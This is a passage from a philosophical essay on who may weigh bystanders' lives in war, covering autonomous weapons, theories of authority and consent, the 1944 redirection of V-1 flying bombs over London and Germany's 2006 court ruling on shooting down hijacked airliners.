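The article adds that family ties are at least as strong as national ones, and that people do not think family ties permit killing an outsider to save a relative. McMahan is less sure. He imagines a parent who can save her child only by doing something that will also kill a bystander. Going ahead seems "more than merely excusable" to him and, he thinks, to many others. If that is right, special ties can sometimes override an outsider's rights, as Lazar's argument requires. McMahan doubts that this matters much in war, because soldiers' ties to the civilians they defend are usually far weaker than a parent's. But Lazar's soldiers act for people whose children are in danger, so much depends on whether a soldier can act on the ties of the people he defends or only on his own.

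### Killing fewer to save more

Loyalty does not justify killing outsiders, and saving more lives than are taken may not justify it either, if killing is worse than failing to save. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* discusses a driver who can reach five drowning people in time only by running over a man lying in the road with a broken leg. Most people think the driver is not permitted to do this, and the article argues that the same is true of a police officer on duty.

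The number of lives at stake still matters to some degree. McMahan holds that people acting in defence may harm bystanders as a side effect only if they prevent significantly more harm than they cause. German constitutional law is stricter and forbids the state from making some of these trade-offs, no matter how many people they would save.

Some legal scholars think governments, unlike private people, should give equal weight to deaths they cause and deaths they fail to prevent. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that if each execution deters 18 murders, a state that refuses to execute is as causally involved in those murders as it would be in an execution. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* replies that the state acts under either policy but kills under only one. A driver whose car is heading for a pedestrian must also act to avoid hitting him, but she still kills him if she hits him.

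It is easier to justify killing some to save more when everyone at risk stands to gain. McMahan imagines a government that holds a hundred innocent prisoners and will kill fifty of them, chosen at random. Soldiers can prevent this with an attack that will kill five prisoners or one that will kill five neutral bystanders. He would choose the first because it raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent, so all of them have reason to want it, whereas the bystanders gain nothing from either attack.

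This implies, as McMahan accepts, that soldiers who can defend their country only by killing either a few of their own civilians or an equal number of neutral ones should kill their own. Partiality towards compatriots would support the opposite choice.

### Age, nationality and usefulness

Most of these writers connect how much a person's life counts to what they have done, what role they have taken on or whether they stand to benefit. Age, nationality and usefulness to society are not conduct by which someone could lose a right. The law of war already protects civilians whichever side they belong to, and Luban thinks most people would be appalled by a law that reserved donated blood for citizens.

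Usefulness is a more tempting reason to value soldiers' lives above civilians', because soldiers are "assets" to their side. Luban calls this double counting because the soldier counts once as a person and again as a military resource, while the civilian counts only once. An army may also have to sacrifice an asset to win, so a soldier's usefulness is sometimes a reason to put him in danger. If his future usefulness counts, so must the civilian's, and she may be a surgeon who would have saved thousands of people. Luban thinks guesses about future usefulness are make-believe and that nobody should rely on them.

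McMahan allows that an army may sometimes need to keep its soldiers alive to win a just war and prevent more wrongful killing. But that reason applies equally when the civilians at risk are from its own country, so a commander who invokes it only when they are foreign is relying on nationality.

The objection that we would be guessing is weaker when lives are ranked by age, because it is easier to predict that a child has more years left than a pensioner than to predict which of them will do more good. Luban's objection to treating people as assets is better. He argues that each person has a worth that does not depend on what others can get out of them. On that view, an old man who is killed is wronged as much as a young one. Someone who thinks death is worse the more life it takes away will not find this decisive, but letting an army choose its victims by age would still be a large further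 step.

### When the weapon has no life to lose

The choice in the opening example changes if the army can send a robot into the building. No soldier has to risk his life to spare the families, so even Kasher and Yadlin's ranking gives little reason to shell them. People who favour autonomous weapons stress that a machine can move closer and wait until it has positively identified its target, because nobody dies if the enemy destroys it.

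In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood grants his opponents' claim that autonomous weapons will aim better than soldiers, process information faster and feel neither fear nor anger. He argues that these advantages count against making the weapons lethal, because machines that have them would have little need to kill. An army wins by leaving enemy soldiers unable to fight, he says, and a bullet through the knee usually does that. Killing is therefore unnecessary if wounding works as well.

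Wood also makes a legal argument. Additional Protocol I bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding bullets, recognises that it is enough to disable enemy soldiers. Wood takes these rules to govern a weapon's design, not where a soldier aims it. But an autonomous weapon's aim is part of its design, so on his view a soldier may lawfully aim at a man's chest in circumstances where software controlling the same rifle may not.

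An obvious reply to Wood's argument is that the robot may be protecting people who, unlike it, have lives to lose. Suppose it is guarding a field hospital, and a gunman will kill ten patients if he gets past. A shot at his legs has a 0.8 chance of stopping him, and a shot at his chest has a 0.95 chance. On average, 2 patients die if the robot aims for the legs and 0.5 if it aims for the chest. The difference of 1.5 lives would be the same if the guard were a soldier. If the robot is guarding an empty warehouse, no patients' lives depend on stopping the gunman, and Wood's argument is much stronger.

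Less lethal force may also fail in other ways. Wood acknowledges that a leg wound can kill someone who gets no treatment, and that a wounded insurgent might still help his side. A drone that explodes on its target cannot aim for the knee. If machines aim less accurately than their advocates expect, both Wood's argument and theirs are weaker.

Wood concedes that necessity does not rule out lethal machines if they are more effective, provided the extra harm serves a military purpose and is proportionate. He puts the burden of proof on the states that want them, because the Protocol requires a state to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. He adds that even where killing is necessary, the machine could request a person's permission. To avoid delays, he would let that person give blanket permission in advance. This removes much of the safeguard, because someone who grants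 blanket permission may know no more about who will die than someone who switches on an ordinary autonomous weapon.

### A case that divides the theorists

Using a machine can remove the risk to the attacker's own soldiers, but people still disagree about how to weigh the other lives at stake. Suppose an army fighting a just war can destroy a rocket launcher that is about to kill ten of its country's civilians. The strike puts no soldier at risk, but it will kill eight foreign civilians who have nothing to do with the war.

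McMahan would forbid a strike that killed eight non-citizens to save ten citizens, because ten deaths are not significantly worse than eight and shared citizenship does not make up the difference. Kasher and Yadlin would probably allow it, because they hold that a state which lets its citizens die when it could and should protect them has done something as bad as killing them. Margalit and Walzer would ask whether the army would fire if the eight were its own citizens, and it might. Lazar would count the defenders' duties to their families in favour of firing, but he does not say how much those duties weigh. Hurka's argument for partiality supports the strike, but the extra weight he gives to harms directly caused counts against it.

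These writers could agree on every fact about the launcher and still disagree about whether to fire. Whoever gives the order, or writes the rule a weapon will follow, has to act on one of these views even though informed people reject it, so it matters who makes that choice and what entitles them to make it.

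## What could entitle anyone to weigh other people's lives

For Augustine and Aquinas, the first requirement of a just war was that whoever waged it had the authority to do so. Most modern lists of the conditions for a just war still include legitimate authority, though philosophers now spend less time on it than on the other conditions. Parry points out that the condition could restrict who may act, so that people without authority may not wage even an otherwise justified war. Or it could extend what people may do, so that soldiers fighting for a legitimate authority may kill in cases where a private person may not.

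Both meanings also apply to a single strike. An officer with sound reasons for firing may still need authority to act on them. If her reasons are unsound, only authority of the second kind could make the killing permissible.

### Nothing beyond a sound justification

Reductivists reject the condition in both senses. In Parry's reconstruction of their argument, a war consists of many acts of force. If everyone harmed is either liable or harmed as the lesser evil, each act is permissible, and combining permissible acts does not create a need for a licence. Neither justification depends on who is acting, so Fabre concludes that even a lone individual can have the right to go to war. Reductivists still think organisation matters, because a rebel with no followers will probably fail, and it is wrong to start a war that has no prospect of success. But they would apply the same test to a government,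 a militia and a private person.

*Legitimate Authority in War* (Benbaji 2015) defends the authority condition but describes a case that seems to favour its critics. A general realises that a rival country is about to attack his own unjustly. The politicians do not see the danger, and waiting for their order would lead to thousands of innocent deaths on both sides. He attacks first, without permission, and lets the politicians believe that the enemy started it. A reductivist can say that the general broke his duty to obey the chain of command and still fought a just war. Fabre similarly thinks it unreasonable to hold that America's part in the Second World War would have been unjust if Roosevelt had gone ahead without the approval of Congress.

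Vicky, who refuses Rachel's help against an attacker, is the obvious counterexample to this view. McMahan and Fabre both accept that a rescuer should respect such a refusal, according to Parry's *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017). But McMahan thinks refusals make little difference when a whole group is under attack. Suppose five people are in a lift and a man who hates them is sawing through the cable. A passer-by could shoot him, but four of the five are pacifists and refuse. She may shoot him anyway to save the fifth, because the pacifists can decide only about their own lives. Almost any large group contains someone who wants to be saved, or a child too young to refuse validly. McMahan concludes that a separate rule about consent would add very little to proportionality and the other familiar conditions.

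Another difficulty, which consent does not resolve, is that Benbaji's general is right by stipulation. A real general in his position would know only that he disagreed with his government, and would feel just as sure if he were mistaken. The principle that whoever is right may act does not help people who disagree about who is right, and even trained people disagree widely about proportionality. Reductivists can reply that they are explaining what makes a killing permissible, not how to find out whether it is. They can add that a sensible general would treat his government's disagreement as evidence that he might be wrong, which gives authority some importance, but only as a guide to the right answer.

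### Consent from the people defended

Parry thinks McMahan is right about the lift, but only because the rescuer harms nobody except the attacker. Saving one willing person is enough to justify killing the attacker, so the four refusals change nothing. They would matter if the rescuer had only a grenade, which would also kill a bystander. Parry assumes, for illustration, that killing one bystander is proportionate only if it saves at least five people. The rescuer may then throw the grenade if all five people in the lift are willing to be saved, but not if four refuse, because she can count only the survival of the one willing person as a benefit.

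This depends on Parry's claim that people have a power over their own good much like their power over their bodies and property. Someone who validly refuses a benefit stops others from using it to justify their actions. Parry supports this with two hospital cases. In the first, a patient refuses on religious grounds to breathe a gas that would save his life, and the doctor may not pump it into his room. In the second, the man in the next bed needs the gas to avoid a lifelong debilitating illness, and the only way to treat him is to fill the ward with it. Parry thinks the doctor may well be permitted to do that, even though the first patient will breathe the gas against his will. The benefit that counts in the second case is smaller than the one refused in the first, but the man who would receive it wants it.

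The share of beneficiaries who can refuse before an intervention becomes wrong varies from case to case. To apply the rule, the rescuer imagines that the people who refuse do not exist, and asks whether the harm to bystanders would still be proportionate. If proportionality requires five beneficiaries for each bystander killed, an intervention that will kill 100 bystanders needs 500 beneficiaries who have not refused. If it would save 1,000 people, half of them can refuse without making it wrong. If it would save 550, it becomes wrong once 51 refuse, although more than 90 per cent are still willing.

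The rule gives individuals a great deal of power over one another. If one of the five in the lift refuses and the rescuer respects the rule, the other four die with him. An objector could say that the person refusing has a duty to help save the others, and that this duty voids his refusal. Parry denies that he has any such duty, or even a moral reason to consent, which is a lot to claim when four other lives depend on his answer.

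In *Authorization and the Morality of War* (2016), Lazar argues that fighting without a community's authorisation has a moral drawback, which counts against the war's proportionality. He also argues that authorisation transfers reasons from the community's members to those who fight. If it does, this explains how soldiers can act on duties that other people owe to their own families, which his argument about associative duties requires. On his view, if democracies are better at obtaining authorisation, a war might be proportionate when a democracy fights it and disproportionate when a dictatorship does.

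But Lazar does not generally let victims veto their own rescue. According to Parry, Lazar argues that a victim's life remains valuable even if he refuses help, so anyone may protect it. Parry replies that a painting may be valuable to everyone, yet its owner can still have the right to dispose of it. He adds that Lazar's argument would let doctors give blood to patients who competently refuse it.

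Even if consent matters, somebody has to decide whose consent counts. Parry considers a state where an ethnic majority is oppressing a minority. If an intervention needs the support of most citizens, the oppressors can veto the rescue of their victims. Giving a say only to the victims leaves out people who have done nothing wrong but may die in bombing or have to take in refugees. Taxpayers in the intervening state may also have a claim to be heard, unless they have a duty to pay for the rescue anyway. Parry does not settle how much weight each group should have.

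The question of standing is hardest to answer for bystanders. The people in the lift can authorise the rescuer to save them, but not to kill a man outside it, because they have no right to give up his life. Parry counts his death as a harm of the same weight whether or not he objects. His refusal therefore makes no difference, although a victim's refusal can stop the rescue.

A defender of the consent requirement can reply that the lesser-evil justification explains why someone may kill bystanders, and that this justification needs nobody's agreement. Consent is a further condition, meant to stop rescuers from forcing their help on people. This seems a fair reply, but consent can explain only what entitles the rescuer to act for the victims, not what entitles her to decide against the bystander.

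One could try to supply the missing consent. McMahan's hundred prisoners would each have reason to agree to an attack that raises their chance of survival, but a neutral bystander has no such reason. The rescuer also cannot dismiss the bystander's refusal on the grounds that he ought to agree. People may have a duty to save others when the sacrifice is small, but few would say that they have a duty to die. Walzer and Hurka have suggested that soldiers, at least, agree to the risk of being killed when they enlist. Parry's *Just War Theory, Legitimate Authority, and Irregular Belligerency* (2015) gives the counterexample of a woman who becomes the bodyguard of a witness against the Mafia. She accepts the danger, but an assassin who shoots her still wrongs her.

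Philosophers also disagree about whether bystanders may defend themselves against a justified attack. In a standard example, bombers in a just war are about to destroy a munitions factory. The raid will kill five innocent people nearby, but it will do enough good to justify their deaths. The five have an anti-aircraft gun. Frowe, McMahan and Victor Tadros hold that they may not shoot the bombers down. Others, including David Rodin and Uwe Steinhoff, hold that they may. If Rodin and Steinhoff are right, the bombers can be justified in killing the five without having any authority that the five must respect.

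### Better judgement

Someone might also be entitled to make a judgement because they would make it better than the person who would otherwise decide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception of authority, is that A has authority over B when B would better follow the reasons that apply to B by obeying A than by trying to follow them directly. This may be because A knows more than B, or because A can coordinate many people who would get in each other's way if each acted alone.

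On this view B must let A's instruction replace her own weighing of the reasons it covers, rather than treat it as one more reason. To see why, suppose an officer has to decide on 100 possible strikes, and that she would judge 80 correctly and her adviser 90. They disagree about 20, and the adviser is right about 15 of those. If she always follows him, she makes 10 mistakes. If she overrules him in 8 of the 20 disagreements, without being able to tell when he is wrong, she will on average correct 2 of his mistakes and add 6 of her own, for a total of 14. She therefore does best to obey every time, even though she knows that some of his instructions are wrong.

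Raz makes an exception for clear mistakes. In *Authority and Harm* (2017), Parry illustrates it with a financial adviser who invests better than his client but sometimes recommends something that loses her 100 dollars. She should follow even the bad recommendations, because detecting them would take the kind of reasoning she is worse at. But if he tells her to burn ten dollars, she should ignore him, even though the loss is smaller, because she can see the mistake at once. Similarly, the officer should refuse an order to strike if she can see, without repeating the adviser's analysis, that it fits no plausible reading of the facts, or if she has good evidence that the adviser is lying or incompetent.

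Parry uses the service conception of authority to argue that a command can justify harm that nothing else justifies. First, in some areas of life, such as war and policing, doing the right thing can involve harming people. Second, people differ in how well they can judge when harm is right and act on that judgement. Some of them will therefore distribute harm better by obeying someone else, and if so they ought to obey. The person they obey will sometimes be wrong, but they would lose the benefits of obedience if they second-guessed every order. So they will sometimes have to obey an order to harm people who are not liable to be harmed and whose deaths are not a lesser evil.

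In his example, lava from a volcano is heading for crowded districts, and the citizens can save many lives by digging trenches that divert it towards emptier ones. Whether any one trench helps depends on where everyone else digs. If the citizens will save more lives by obeying their government than by each using their own judgement, they must dig where it tells them to. This holds even in some cases where the government has miscalculated and a trench will send lava onto people whose deaths do not save enough others to justify them. British officials faced a similar choice in 1944, with German flying bombs in place of lava.

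Parry thinks it would be arbitrary to exempt harm from the general argument for a duty to obey, though most people's first reaction is that no such duty could extend to harming others. If the aim of acting better can make a mistaken order binding in other matters, he argues, it should also do so where acting well matters most. In some areas, such as choosing a partner or a religion, choosing for oneself is more important than choosing well, but he finds it very hard to believe that deciding whom to harm is one of them.

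A subtler objection is that an expert's order gives the citizens only evidence about what is right, so if the order is wrong, they have an excuse for the harm but not a justification. Parry's main reply is that authorities often help by coordinating people, and a reason to coordinate is a reason to act, whatever anyone believes. A digger has to join his trench to the next one even if he would have put both somewhere else. This reply works well for the volcano but less well for an officer who consults an expert about a single house, where there may be nothing to coordinate. For such cases, Parry suggests that someone can have reason to obey an expert whose verdicts are right no more often than her own, if her own mistakes would be more serious, though he says this reply needs more work.

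The argument is also limited because an authority may be good at keeping deaths down but bad at sharing danger fairly. In that case, its orders do not displace concerns about fairness. A digger who sees that every trench leads to the same poor district may weigh that against the order, and sometimes it will be reason enough to disobey.

Parry and Viehoff's *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges* adds a stricter test. The legal philosopher Adil Haque argues that the laws of war have authority over soldiers because soldiers are bad at judging who is liable, especially when they are frightened or full of hatred. Parry and Viehoff object that it is not enough for soldiers to do better by obeying than they would otherwise. If a soldier could, even with her weaknesses, adopt a third method that is better than both, the rules do not bind her. They also hold that if she violates someone's rights,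 this kind of permission does not protect her from blame, from having to pay compensation, or from defensive force.

Raz's test compares how well B acts with and without A's instructions, so in principle A need not be a general, an official or even a person. A retired engineer who understood lava better than the government might have authority over the diggers, at least if they could coordinate by listening to him. Some philosophers, including Andrei Marmor and David Enoch, would add that an institution or social practice must recognise the authority, but Parry leaves that open. Authority under the test can also be limited to certain people and decisions, so an adviser may have it over a new recruit but not over a veteran, and about one kind of target but not another. Parry thinks many states would fail the test for war as a whole.

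But the test measures only how well A serves B, the person who obeys, and ignores whether A does anything for the people B will kill. Parry accepts this and argues that an order gives a reason only to the people it addresses. If soldiers obey a legitimate but mistaken order to seize part of a neighbouring country, the people who live there may fight back. An innocent man whom the police arrest by mistake should not resist, though he could resist a private citizen who made the same mistake. Parry's explanation is that the authority that commands the police also commands the man to submit. Foreign civilians under a bomb are in the same position as the neighbours, so they have no duty to accept the result, however good the commander's advisers are.

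### Public office

Most people would say that the general in Benbaji's story lacked something the government had, even though he judged better. Benbaji tries to explain this difference by distinguishing the people in whose name a war is fought, the people it is meant to benefit, and the people whose money and safety it puts at risk. In a war of national defence these are usually the same people, but in a humanitarian intervention they may not be. He argues that each group is entitled to veto the war.

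Benbaji relies on Raz to justify a veto for the people who benefit from a war and the people who bear its burdens. Political leaders can win fame and power from a successful war at little personal risk, so they are tempted to fight wars they should not. The supposed beneficiaries know better than leaders what the war's aim is worth to them, and the people who bear the burdens have every reason to notice a less burdensome way to achieve it. If either group refuses, the war is probably unjust or unnecessary, so leaders will do better by respecting the veto than by trusting their own judgement. His example is Finland fighting the Soviet Union with no hope of winning, only to avoid surrendering without a fight. The government could ask Finns to do that only if they themselves thought it worth fighting for.

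The people in whose name a state fights may have no special insight into whether the war is just, so Benbaji defends their veto by appealing to fairness instead. He imagines two parties who disagree about how to use some resources that will vanish unless they settle the matter. The winner would gain 10 units and the loser would lose 2. A fair procedure that gives each an even chance is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 units to each in advance, while deadlock is worth nothing. Both should therefore accept the procedure, which works only if the loser respects the result. The chain of command is a procedure of this kind. By going around it, the general excluded his fellow citizens from a decision he made in their name.

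This lets Benbaji concede a good deal to the reductivists. A just war remains just after a veto, but the people subject to the veto would be wrong to fight it. He also allows exceptions, for instance when the public is clearly mistaken or badly misinformed. A small group that fights only for itself, at its own expense, needs nobody else's permission.

The law of armed conflict also distinguishes between people by their position. The legal scholar Chehtman points out that it binds both sides equally but gives only some fighters combatant status. That status normally protects them from prosecution for lawful acts of war.

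Benbaji gives no veto to the enemy civilians who will die. When he refers to those who bear a war's burdens, he means people on the side that fights it, and he admits that leaders can satisfy them by shifting the risk onto others. He suggests that this may have been Bill Clinton's reason for ruling out ground troops in Kosovo. If the veto is valid, he says, proportionate harm to civilians is acceptable even when soldiers could have reduced it by taking more risk. Luban rejects this appeal to what the public at home will tolerate. Giving citizens more control over a war can therefore make it worse for people outside the state.

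One possible reply is to widen the public in whose name the state acts. Luban defended the Kosovo intervention by arguing that human beings should be ashamed to stand by in the face of barbarism. Benbaji takes this to suggest that the intervening state must act in the name of the international community, which would include the people being bombed. Critics answer that the United States cannot claim to represent that community when it intervenes only where its own interests are at stake. Some philosophers would prefer an international institution with its own professional force. Parry notes that if being at risk from an intervention gives people a say in it, even people in neighbouring countries should have one.

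A state that cannot consult bystanders in advance can still answer to them afterwards. It can explain why it fired, let survivors challenge the explanation and pay compensation. As Parry observes, a justification for causing harm does not usually remove the duty to compensate for it. But the dead cannot be compensated, and paying for the damage does not give a trespasser the right to have entered. Accountability looks more like a condition for keeping the power to decide than a reason for having it. It still matters a lot to the people at risk, because officials who know they will have to explain a strike have more reason to be careful.

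### Nobody has the standing

Someone could conclude from these difficulties that nobody is entitled to weigh bystanders' lives. The people being defended cannot consent on bystanders' behalf, an expert has authority only over the people that authority serves, and a state gets its authority from its own members. Perhaps only the bystander himself may decide to give up his life for others.

Parry discusses an idea that supports this view, though he does not hold the view himself. If people mattered only for the amount of wellbeing in their lives, they would be mere "receptacles" of value, and it would be right to sacrifice any of them for a larger total. Many philosophers reject this because each person has a separate life, and a gain to one does not make up for a loss to another. Parry uses this objection to explain why people may refuse benefits, but he accepts that a great enough good can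 override a bystander's rights. A stricter philosopher would say that overriding those rights already treats the bystander as a receptacle. Germany's constitutional court took a similar position in a 2006 case about hijacked airliners.

Philosophical anarchism leads to a different conclusion. Robert Paul Wolff argues that a command is either redundant, because it tells people to do what they already had reason to do, or harmful, because it tells them to do something else. This is an argument against obeying anyone. It leaves people free to act on their own judgement, including about whom to kill, so it has more in common with reductivism.

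If nobody may weigh bystanders' lives, hardly any modern war is permissible, since nearly all of them kill bystanders. Some people will accept that conclusion. The more troubling problem is that people also die when we refuse to choose. If nobody may redirect the lava, it will flow into the crowded districts, where the residents did not authorise anyone to leave it alone.

The natural answer is that a person who leaves the lava alone lets people die but does not kill anyone, and the same is true of the driver who will not run over the injured man. This is persuasive when about as many people would die either way, but few people would let a city burn to protect one farmhouse.

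The view is easier to defend if it rules out only some choices. It might, for example, forbid deciders to rank people by age or usefulness but let them save the larger number. If only one of two people in equal danger can be saved, a decider can toss a coin, which gives each the same chance without ranking them. But a coin does not avoid the problem when the numbers differ, because someone who tosses a coin between saving one person and saving a thousand has decided that the extra 999 lives do not matter to the choice.

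These answers can be combined. Benbaji uses Raz's test to support two of his three vetoes, and anyone who requires consent or office can also require a sound justification. The table shows what each answer requires of the person deciding and what it means for bystanders who have not agreed to anything.

| View | What the decider needs | Position of the bystanders who would die |
|---|---|---|
| No special authority | Nothing beyond being right that liability or a lesser evil justifies the harm | Their deaths count as a cost, whether or not they object |
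| Consent | A sound justification, and enough people among those defended who have not refused | Their deaths count as a cost, but their refusal gives them no veto |
| Better judgement | Competence: others must act better by obeying than by any other method open to them, and the mistake must not be clear | They have no duty to submit unless the authority also binds them |
| Public office | An office that lets the decider act for the public, respect for the public's veto, and accountability afterwards | They have no veto unless the public includes them, but may be owed an explanation and their families compensation |
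| Nobody has the standing | No qualification is enough, at least for some choices | Only they could agree to give up their lives |

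## Two governments that asked whether they might choose

In 1944, British officials faced a version of Parry's volcano when they had to decide whether to steer German flying bombs away from central London, towards suburbs where they would kill fewer people. In 2006, a German court had to decide whether the state may shoot down a hijacked airliner with its passengers on board. Both the officials and the court asked whether a government may make such a choice at all, not just which choice would save more lives.

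### London, 1944

Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London in June 1944. Each flew a preset distance and then fell, so German engineers could correct the range only if they knew where earlier bombs had landed. The British press was censored and the Germans could not fly reconnaissance planes over London, so they asked their spies there to report the impacts, but many of those spies were by then working for the British.

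In *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm* (2015), the philosopher Susanne Burri uses government files to reconstruct what followed. The Germans were probably aiming at Charing Cross, but the bombs' average point of impact was in Dulwich, about four miles to the south-east. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee in charge of home defence, proposed increasing the error by having the double agents report mostly bombs that had fallen to the north and west, so that the Germans would think they were overshooting and shorten the range.

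The agents would report real explosions, because the Germans might find out about invented ones. John Masterman's *The Double-Cross System* (1972), an insider's history of the double agents, explains that if a bomb had hit St Paul's Cathedral, reporting a hit on a cinema in Islington would have been useless.

The armed forces' Chiefs of Staff approved the plan in early July and told the deceivers to go ahead for the time being. But they did not think they had the authority to decide a matter involving civilian lives, so they asked the War Cabinet to back them. On 28 July, with Winston Churchill absent, the ministers refused. They held that it "was not for the Government to authorise" action that would increase casualties in parts of South London, and they thought their position would be "indefensible" if it became public. They told the deceivers to confuse the enemy instead.

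Findlater Stewart replied within days that this was impracticable. The agents had to report something to keep the Germans' trust, and the Germans would average their reports. If the average was accurate, the Germans would correct their aim. As a fallback, he proposed trying to keep the bombs where they were already falling.

A report of 2 August, after the ministers' refusal, estimated how the options would affect civilian deaths. Moving the average point of impact six miles further south-east would mean 1,600 fewer deaths a month than letting the Germans believe they were on target. It would mean 2,200 fewer than giving them an accurate picture, according to a 2016 article by Burri. Her thesis says a shift to Charing Cross would cause 500 extra deaths a month, which would make the second difference 2,100 rather than 2,200.

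On 15 August, with Churchill present, the ministers issued new orders. The deceivers were to stop the bombs from moving north-west and keep confirming the Germans' belief that they did not need to lengthen the range. They could also, "within limits", take steps to strengthen that belief.

### Was Morrison overruled?

Popular accounts tell this as the story of a minister who objected and lost. In *The Double-Cross*, an article on a website about the flying bombs, the home secretary Herbert Morrison asks "Who are we to play God?" during a heated argument with Churchill. According to Forces War Records, a military history site, he asked a similar question and was overruled.

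The files that Burri cites show that Churchill missed the July meeting and that the ministers who opposed the plan won. The line about God comes from a 1971 memoir by Sefton Delmer, who had worked for British intelligence. He was repeating what had filtered down to the deception staff, so Morrison may never have said it. Delmer himself wrote that Morrison's view "won the day". The popular accounts are more accurate about August, when the ministers loosened their order but still did not expressly approve the original plan.

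The August order gave considerable discretion to the people who carried it out. Burri cannot establish exactly how they interpreted it, but she thinks the results suggest they kept trying to draw the bombs south-east. The average point of impact of the V-1s that fell on Greater London was in Beckenham, eight miles from Charing Cross, while German intelligence believed they were hitting the centre.

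From September the deceivers also misled the Germans about where V-2 rockets were landing. The Germans could calculate when each rocket had landed, so the agents reported real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had fallen five to eight miles short. The deceivers and the military took care not to involve ministers again. In January 1945 General Ismay wrote that the Chiefs of Staff had burnt their fingers by bringing ministers into the business, and that he did not want to risk it a second time.

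Masterman credits the deception with helping to save "many thousands of lives". He relies on an expert who calculated how many more people would have died if the average point of impact had been five miles further west. But the V-1s were falling about four miles short before the deception began, so the Germans' error probably saved some of those lives.

The Chiefs of Staff referred the choice to ministers because they doubted they had the authority to make it. The ministers said the government didn't have that authority either, but then gave an order loose enough to let officials choose, and those officials never had to answer to anyone in South London.

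### Did the ministers have a point?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover thought the ministers were relying on the distinction between doing harm and letting it happen. On his reading, redirecting the bombs would have been an act, and leaving them alone only an omission. Burri replies that every option they considered required action, because somebody had to tell the agents what to report. Doing nothing would have meant ending all communication with the Germans, which the ministers did not order.

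She also considers the doctrine of double effect, which holds that causing harm as a means to a good end is harder to justify than causing it as a side effect. Findlater Stewart's plan did need bombs to explode in north-west London so that the agents could report them, and those bombs would kill people. But each bomb had already fallen by the time the agents used it, and the British would not have caused any explosion in order to report it.

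Burri finds a better reason in equality. A government owes all its citizens equal protection, and she does not think it meets that duty just by counting each life as one. A defender of the plan could say that before anyone knew where the bombs would fall, every citizen had reason to want the policy that killed fewest. Burri answers with a hypothetical case in which an enemy will bomb several cities unless a state hands over a hundred of its citizens for execution. Handing them over might minimise deaths, but it would hardly treat the hundred as equals. Redirecting the bombs was much less extreme, since it condemned nobody to certain death, but it too singled out some people to bear the worst of the attack.

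Governments may sometimes endanger some citizens to protect others. The British also put anti-aircraft guns and barrage balloons in thinly populated country outside London, where bombs brought down on their way to the city might land on villagers. Burri thinks this was compatible with equality, because the villagers took on a small part of a danger Londoners already faced and remained much safer than them. Redirection would have moved the worst of the danger onto people south-east of Dulwich.

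She still concludes that redirection was better overall. Confusing the Germans would have made it hard to predict where the bombs would fall next, but it would not have spread the danger equally, and it might have led to some 2,000 more deaths a month. The case for keeping the bombs on Dulwich is stronger, because nobody would have been worse off than if the agents had gone silent. But one district would have continued to bear the worst of the attack, and 1,600 more people would have died each month than under redirection. Burri (2019), in *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, again holds that the ministers had moral reason for their qualms, but that redirection could have been part of the best response.

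Burri's thesis attaches the condition that anyone who redirects a threat must try as hard to stop it as they should have when it endangered more people. If they try less hard once fewer people are at risk, those people are in danger partly to save everyone else some effort.

This was a reasonable worry in 1944. Ministers worked in Whitehall, close to Charing Cross, and Burri notes that most politicians would have lived north of the river, while many of the poorer working classes lived in South London. People in the worst-hit areas wrote to newspapers that the attacks would soon end if they were falling on Whitehall. In February 1945 Churchill complained that the Air Ministry was not trying as hard as it would have to if the bombs were falling there. South Londoners could complain about the lack of effort, but the deception was secret, so they could not hold the government to any promise that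 went with it.

### Germany, 2006

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt. After this and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act, which took effect in January 2005. Section 14(3) let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. They first had to try milder measures, such as diverting the plane or firing warning shots. Only the defence minister or an authorised deputy could give the order to shoot it down.

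President Horst Köhler signed the law but urged the constitutional court to review it, according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes*. Six people who often flew brought a complaint. The Federal Constitutional Court declared section 14(3) of the law void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (1 BvR 357/05).

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, allows parliament to limit the right to life, but it makes human dignity inviolable. The court took this to mean that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane are helpless, and the hijackers are already treating them as objects. The court held that if the state shot down the plane, it would also be treating the passengers as objects, because it would be killing them to save others and deciding unilaterally whether they live.

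The court rejected the suggestion that passengers consent to this risk when they board, calling it an "entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the idea that the passengers have become part of the weapon, because it thought this denied their humanity. The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but only by means the constitution allows.

The judges also doubted that a minister would know enough to decide. A pilots' association told them that interceptor crews can see little of what is happening on board, and that the hijackers' aims would usually be guesswork until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that messages from the cabin have to go through the cockpit to reach the ground, and that the situation can change in seconds. The Frankfurt hijacker was a confused man acting alone, and he landed after his demands were met.

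### If the passengers are doomed anyway

Critics of the court's position reply that the passengers will die whatever the state does. Suppose there are 100 of them, and the crash would also kill 500 people in a building. If the air force shoots down the plane, the passengers die a few minutes earlier and the 500 survive. Redirecting the bombs in London would have killed some people who would otherwise have survived. Shooting down the plane seems to kill nobody who would otherwise have lived, provided that the wreckage falls on empty ground.

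The Federal Constitutional Court answered that the constitution protects each life equally, however little of it is left. It added that usually nobody can be sure the passengers are doomed. They might, for example, do something that makes shooting down the plane unnecessary, as may have happened on the fourth plane on 11 September.

Uncertainty is a strong reason not to trust a minister with this power, but that reason would not apply if the outcome were certain. The equal protection argument does not fully answer the objection, because critics need not claim that a life with five minutes left is worth less than any other. They can say that shooting down the plane takes five minutes from each passenger and gives decades to the people in the building. To reject this, the court has to hold that the state may not deliberately kill innocent people to save others, however little those killed would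 lose.

That view is defensible, but the court's description of the passengers as "killed as a means to save others" is questionable. Shooting down the plane would work just as well if the passengers were not on it. In that respect they resemble civilians who die as a side effect of an attack on a military target. Those civilians are often as helpless as the passengers, so if helplessness makes the killing a violation of dignity, the same reasoning would seem to rule out many lawful air strikes.

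### Attackers alone on board

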